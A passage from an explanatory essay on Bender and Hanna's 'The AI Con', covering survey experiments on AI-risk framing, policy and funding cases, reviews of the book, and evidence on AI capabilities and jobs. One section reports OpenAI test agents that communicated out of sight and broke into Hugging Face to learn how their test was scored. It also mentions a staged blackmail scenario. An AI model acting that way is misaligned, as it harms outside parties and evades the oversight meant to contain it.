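| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

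The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, although the effect was not significant when the third study repeated the question on a ten-point scale. In the first study they also made people slightly more worried about immediate harm, which is the opposite of distraction. Only one result supports Bender and Hanna. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. That result missed significance by only a thousandth of a point, which is a weak reason to dismiss it. A better reason to doubt it is that the third study, which had more participants, found a small difference in the other direction.

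In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public to demand regulation of AI, came to a compatible conclusion in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction is too weak to draw attention away from those subjects, and people who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about the harms on Bender and Hanna's list.

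The experiments are limited, partly because five headlines are very little compared with years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every risk as highly worrying, whereas a Senate committee has limited time and a foundation has limited money to divide among risks. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

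### Lawmakers and funders

Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on institutions, so the evidence about them comes from individual cases, and people on both sides can choose the ones that support their view.

Hanna's example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. She said on the Sanders episode that the bill took "all the other oxygen out of the room" and closed off policy on discrimination, labour, copyright and data. The bill did dominate news about AI policy that summer. But in the same month as the veto, the governor signed a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, which is one of the areas Hanna said the bill had closed off. For the other areas, she would need to show that particular bills failed because SB 1047 took up the time.

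The Senate forums are an even weaker example. Bender brought them up to counter Sanders's complaint that the Senate was ignoring extinction, since one of the nine forums was entirely about it. That fact rebuts the complaint, but it also means that the other eight forums were mainly about other subjects.

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had warned that talk of hypothetical harms diverts resources, called it "quite comprehensive". Britain's AI safety summit a few days later fits the distraction claim better. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects closely related to extinction, and only one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said other bodies were better placed to handle those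 issues.

Loi and colleagues describe another case from Washington, which they call a direct channel of influence. In 2022 a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, placed a technology fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of the four senators leading the forums. The placement shows that effective altruists had access to a relevant office, but they seem to have gained little from it, since only one of the nine forums was devoted to their main concern.

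Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. That is far more than critics of the industry usually get, but it counts as a diversion only if the money would otherwise have gone to them. Hanna's own institute, DAIR, did not lose out at first. The Ford Foundation gave it $1 million over three years in 2021, and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, just after the wave of extinction warnings. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Foundations plan their grants many months ahead, so these early figures can't rule out a slower shift of money towards extinction risk.

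It is at least clear how such a drift could happen. Some longtermists multiply the probability of extinction by the number of people who might ever live. Loi and colleagues point out that even a 1% chance then outweighs any harm that affects only people alive today, including violations of their rights. A funder who reasons this way will always put extinction first. Most voters don't reason this way, which would explain how the survey results could hold for the public but not for a few very rich foundations.

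### Taking both seriously

AlgorithmWatch's position shows that someone can accept much of this criticism without dismissing the long-term risk. Loi and colleagues say the organisation takes short-, mid- and long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI "as the sole focus". They agree with longtermists that future people matter. They object to the longtermist arithmetic because it makes experts' guesses about an unprecedented event look like measured frequencies, and because dignity and justice don't fit into it.

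Loi and colleagues also think longtermists overlook slower routes to disaster. Human rights violations can weaken democracy, weak democracies are bad at cooperating with other countries, and countries that can't cooperate can't deal with a threat to everyone's existence. They find this about as plausible as a machine that escapes control, though they concede that the bias they suspect would have to be studied empirically. They work mostly on the present, assessing how automated systems affect fundamental rights and investigating data centres, discrimination and the conditions of people who train AI.

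Bender and Hanna would approve of most of that list, but they won't share a platform with people who fear extinction. Maréchal gave the reason most bluntly on the Sanders episode. Colleagues at progressive nonprofits tell her that the same policies would deal with both discrimination and extinction, and she answers that this is impossible because the extinction risk is made up. Her conclusion doesn't follow. If a law let outsiders inspect a model before a company sold it, they could check whether it was racially biased and whether it would help someone build weapons. The law would protect people from the bias even if the weapons risk turned out not to be real.

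AlgorithmWatch's position also holds up better if Bender is wrong about what machines can do, because its case for holding companies to account doesn't depend on whether anyone ever builds a superintelligence. Hanna has not moved towards that position. In September 2026 she appeared on a podcast from American University, and CECE's *Stop Worrying About AI Doomsday. Worry About This* (2026) lists her subjects as centralised power, hidden and exploited labour, and environmental harm. All three deserve worry even if she is wrong about doomsday, but the title's advice to stop worrying about doomsday depends on her being right.

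## How were the episode and the book received, and has their low estimate of AI held up?

The interview attracted almost no published comment. Apart from its page at Tech Won't Save Us, it appears online mostly in podcast listings and reposts, so nearly all the reaction reported here is to the book.

Nine days after the American publication, Hanna told Hendrix that trying to educate policymakers had been "really awful". Readers and podcast listeners were more encouraging, telling her they had been waiting for someone to put what they felt about AI into one text. Most reviewers were friendly too. The most serious complaint from the others was that Bender and Hanna underrate the technology.

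### The friendly reviews

Bender and Hanna's website has a *Reviews* page of praise for The AI Con. The Guardian's reviewer found them "refreshingly sarcastic" and agreed that relying on AI is bad for everyone. Nature's reviewer enjoyed watching some of the industry's largest claims collapse "on closer inspection". The review in Science comes closest to the book's view of doomers, listing "apocalyptic fears" alongside exaggerated promises as things that keep the con going.

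Authors choose such quotations to sell books, so they usually leave out the complaints. The website quotes Publishers Weekly calling the book a "scathing takedown" but omits its reviewer's warning that the narrative sometimes risks becoming "an undigested series of anecdotes". It also quotes Luke Munn, a researcher at the University of Queensland, who wrote that the book successfully shows AI to be a con. In the full review, which Scroll.in republished, Munn adds that fossil fuels, private cars and factory automation had similar consequences, and that these hardly slowed their spread. Even the line from New Scientist contains a reservation, since it says that many of the arguments about harm are correct whether or not the systems "might be more powerful than they suggest".

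The longest favourable review is *The Parrot in the Machine* (Gleick, 2025), in the New York Review of Books. Gleick begins with a 1950 experiment in which the mathematician Claude Shannon had his wife, Betty, guess a passage from a detective story one letter at a time. She was right 69% of the time, because she knew the patterns of English. Gleick argues that ChatGPT extends the same method with vastly more text and computing power. He writes that large language models "do not think, and they do not understand", and that they cannot form mental models of the world. He thought several predictions about AI needed correcting, including one by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who expected that as early as 2026 an AI would be able to prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.

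The technology journalist Wendy Grossman also liked the book, praising it for avoiding both doomerism and boosterism. She thought it unusual in asking what else people could have done with the money and resources spent on AI.

### The complaints

Wink has spent twenty years as a reporter listening to technology companies' pitches. He admires Bender and Hanna's work but thought their book was clearly too caustic, just as the futurist Ray Kurzweil's is too optimistic. He thought they had stopped listening to anyone who builds the technology.

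While Adelstein objected mainly to the book's logic, LLRX's *Book Review*, by a lawyer who writes about legal technology, objects to Bender and Hanna's grasp of the subject. The reviewer agrees with them about the energy data centres use and the loss of the mentoring that turns beginners into experts. But he says they add little to *AI Snake Oil*, a book by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that came out about seven months earlier. He considers that book stronger on the technology, and fairer because Narayanan and Kapoor admit that generative AI is already useful. He also notes that Bender and Hanna's preface promises careful credit to sources, yet on page 97 they attack a Wharton professor's view of AI in education without naming him. The professor was Ethan Mollick, whose own book on working with AI had been a bestseller that spring.

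LLRX's reviewer goes too far in attributing to Bender and Hanna the "risible claim that AI is always worthless". Wink's notes show that in the book they approve of spellcheckers and radiology tools, which each do one task. The reviewer's stronger example is an interview in which the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz told them that ChatGPT had helped him make the most of a short holiday in Paris. They advised Kantrowitz, who doesn't speak French, to forget about efficiency, look at French newspapers and ask people in the city for tips. They may be right about what makes a good holiday, but they didn't show that ChatGPT hadn't helped him.

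Leo Laporte, a veteran technology broadcaster, had much the same disagreement with them on his show Intelligent Machines. He said he finds real value in Claude Code, which helps him write programs, and in the AI search engine Perplexity. According to the network's summary of the conversation, labelled "AI-created, human-edited", Bender and Hanna accept some uses of machine learning if the makers define the task well, test the system and train it on suitable data, but they do not extend this to chatbots. When Laporte suggested that the environmental cost might be comparable to that of Zoom calls, his co-host Paris Martineau said this was like comparing a forest fire to a match. Laporte also suggested that Bender and Hanna were fighting a losing battle. Bender replied that society had made a mistake with cars, after the tyre industry lobbied to tear up railways, and did not have to repeat it.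 Munn uses cars to make the opposite point, that people can know a technology does harm and adopt it anyway.

The economist Brad DeLong agrees with nearly everything Bender and Hanna say about hype, but he was frustrated by a discussion of the book he attended at Berkeley in October 2025, where the speakers included Hanna and Timnit Gebru. In *Notes on the Berkeley "The AI Con" Book Launch Event*, he writes that the panel agreed AI was not a mind and was not about to become a digital god, but hardly anyone said what it was. DeLong found it astonishing that "this roiling boil of linear algebra" could come so close to passing for a person in conversation. He thought nobody could understand why investors were committing hundreds of billions of dollars without first explaining that. He called the pairing of boosters and doomers one of the book's great strengths, though he said he had yet to read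 it through.

Some sympathetic readers think it doesn't matter whether the technology works. Munn writes that AI "doesn't need to work for it to work", because managers who believe in it will reorganise newsrooms and hospitals around it anyway. Schroeder, in *The AI Con by Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna*, tells fellow university teachers that calling out hype won't stop anyone from imposing AI on them, and that only a larger and stronger labour movement might. Both have a point about power, but whether the technology works still matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to buy it, and even more to anyone wondering whether it is dangerous.

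### What a model can learn from text

Researchers can test Gleick's claim that language models cannot form a model of the world. The India Forum's *Sharp on Industry, Thin on Science* (2025), by the physicist Suvrat Raju, describes one such test. Researchers trained a language model only on lists of moves from Othello games, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. When they examined the model's internals, they found that it had developed its own representation of the game. Researchers had earlier tried a smaller version of the experiment with chess.

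Raju also argues that a model that responds sensibly to long and unfamiliar inputs can't be repeating sentences from memory. A modern model has a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words, so there are over 100,000⁶, or 10³⁰, possible sequences of six tokens, far more than all the sentences anyone has ever written.

The counting argument is weaker than the experiment, because Bender never said that models only recite. Her 2021 paper describes them as stitching together pieces of language according to how likely they are to go together, and even a very crude program can produce new sentences that way. The Othello result is harder for her to answer, because the model was trained on text that never describes a board and still developed something that corresponds to one. She could still say that the model doesn't know what a wooden disc is. That may be true, but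 a buyer couldn't tell from it what the model can do. Munn similarly says that a simulation of thinking is sufficient in many domains.

Raju agrees that software for predicting how people will behave, such as the tools that advise American judges on bail, deserves to be called a con. Evidence on medical prediction software supports this view. According to Wink's notes on the book, studies found that a widely criticised program for spotting sepsis in hospital patients missed about two-thirds of cases. LLRX's reviewer also accepts that such older systems have serious problems, but says that Bender and Hanna mislead readers by lumping them in with chatbots. In their first chapter, Bender and Hanna themselves criticise the term "AI" for lumping unlike things together.

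Raju also finds it inexplicable that the book discusses researchers' misuse of AI without mentioning that the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went partly to work that used an AI model to make major advances in predicting how proteins fold.

### Proofs and programs

By late 2026 there was much stronger evidence than board games. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about which calculations have a shortcut. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) discussed this in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

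The permanent of a square grid of numbers with n rows and n columns is a sum of products. Each product multiplies one number from each row, with no two from the same column, and the sum includes every possible choice. There are n! choices, which is more than two quintillion for a 20-by-20 grid. The determinant, which students meet in their first algebra course, uses the same products but subtracts half of them, and this small change makes it possible to compute quickly. Mathematicians had suspected since the late 1970s that the permanent has no such shortcut. The new proofs establish that, over ordinary numbers, the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of n.

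Both proofs come with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of an argument mechanically, so a text that merely resembled a proof would fail.

Software provides a similar test, because a program has to run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) described moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. Claude rewrote about 535,000 lines of code in eleven days, with one engineer supervising. Fourteen months before the rewrite was published, Hanna told Hendrix about an assistant that could not properly fix an off-by-one error.

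These results refute the view that language models only produce plausible text. They also fulfil part of the forecast that Gleick mocked, since AI has now proved unsolved theorems and rewritten a difficult codebase, though it has not yet written very good novels. Gleick quotes the book's claim that companies use the term "AI" to make people think software can do things that "intrinsically require human judgment, perception, or creativity". Bender and Hanna's claim is now especially hard to defend. Either software can do things that require human creativity, or settling a question that had defeated mathematicians for over forty years doesn't require it, in which case very few tasks can safely be said to require these human qualities.

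Almost everybody was slow to see this coming. In January 2026 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who follows AI closely, judged that the best models could solve problems at about the level of a math contest. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* says that judgement was obsolete by May. Bender and Hanna finished their manuscript more than a year before Litt gave his assessment. But Bender's argument is about what a system trained on text can ever do, so new models count against it. They don't count against Litt in the same way, because he was describing what models could do at the time.

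Neither Bender nor Hanna seems to have published a response to the proofs. In a June encyclopedia article, *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) repeated her case that the term was marketing from the start, and added that it helped McCarthy and his colleagues distance themselves from Norbert Wiener's rival field of cybernetics. The history may well be right, but it has no bearing on what the software can do seventy years later. In *🎯🦜*, a close reading of the parrot paper, Salvaggio (2026) calls the paper's analogy "increasingly contested" and notes that both Bender and her co-author Margaret Mitchell wrote updates on it this year.

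Another part of their outlook holds up fairly well against AI's results in mathematics. Collas (2026), a mathematician, accepts in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that language models are refuting old conjectures and solving open problems for a few thousand dollars. He argues that theorems and proofs were always the residue of mathematical work and that its real product is human understanding. Bender says almost the same about student essays. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported on other mathematicians who were unhappy with OpenAI's approach when it released ten results in August. These objections don't make the proofs less correct. Someone can think that AI is very good at mathematics and also bad for mathematicians, and Bender and Hanna would have a stronger argument if they said so.

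### The break-in at Hugging Face

In May 2026 Bender dismissed Tegmark's story of a blackmailing AI as interactive fiction, because Anthropic's staff had invented the situation. Two months later, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models.

The evaluation group METR (2026) investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

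The agents had a task, and breaking into someone else's computers looked like a way to do better at it. Doomers had been describing this pattern for years, though on a much larger scale. The incident also makes Hanna's questions about human responsibility more pressing, since OpenAI chose to run the test and had the job of keeping the agents contained.

Still, a break-in is far less serious than extinction, and METR itself does not think catastrophe is close. In October it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim is correct, mainly because the models' capabilities are limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. But it also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

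Bender and Hanna could cite this as support, since an organisation that takes the danger seriously agrees that today's models are too weak to cause a catastrophe. But if people are safe mainly because the models are limited, they become less safe as the models improve, and the models improved a great deal in 2026.

### Money and jobs

The notes for Marx's episode describe companies that "flounder under the weight of unmet promises". But Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rose to $17 billion, from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Grossman's October 2025 review quoted a projection of $85 billion in revenue for the market in 2029. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic alone was already bringing in $68 billion a year.

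The company also had an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter and a net loss of $23.3 billion, most of it an accounting charge on convertible notes. It had promised to spend about $895 billion, largely on computing. Twelvefold growth in a year is hard to explain if the product does nothing useful, although hype can sell a product once, and perhaps for several years to managers afraid of missing out. The spending commitments are a better argument for Bender and Hanna's view that this is a bubble. A useful technology can still ruin investors who overpay for it, as Britain's railways did in the 1840s.

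Bender and Hanna's doubts about AI's effect on productivity have held up better than their doubts about its abilities. The Danish survey that Hanna cited is now out of date, but in November 2026 the economist Jason Furman still called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*. He estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom. AI can settle a famous conjecture, but it has not yet clearly changed how much the average worker produces. Companies take time to reorganise around a new tool, and much office work falls outside the tasks AI does best.

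Readers have had trouble working out what the book predicts about jobs. Wink's notes give a fuller version of the book's slogan about worse jobs, which limits the claim to "the vast majority of cases". Yet a Goodreads reviewer complains that they can't tell whether Bender and Hanna think AI will replace jobs, because the two also quote Goldman Sachs and conclude that the bank has found a way to save money by replacing people. On Laporte's show, Hanna said that Duolingo had replaced experienced writers with software that did the work badly. Bender and Hanna most likely mean that bosses will replace some workers whether or not the AI is any good, and that most of the others will end up looking after it.

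Raju thinks this underestimates the threat to programmers. He compares Bengaluru's software workers to the mill workers of Mumbai and Ahmedabad, who were fairly privileged until the textile mills shut about forty years ago and they fell into poverty. He expects some programmers to end up in worse-paid and less secure jobs, a prediction fairly close to the book's slogan.

A study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, reported in Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers name AI as a possible cause, but it can't be the only one, since the chatbots of early 2023 were too unreliable to do much office work.

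The researchers also found that the gap comes from employers not hiring rather than layoffs. If AI is behind part of it, the book's slogan would be roughly true for people who already have an office job, but people still looking for one could take no comfort from it.
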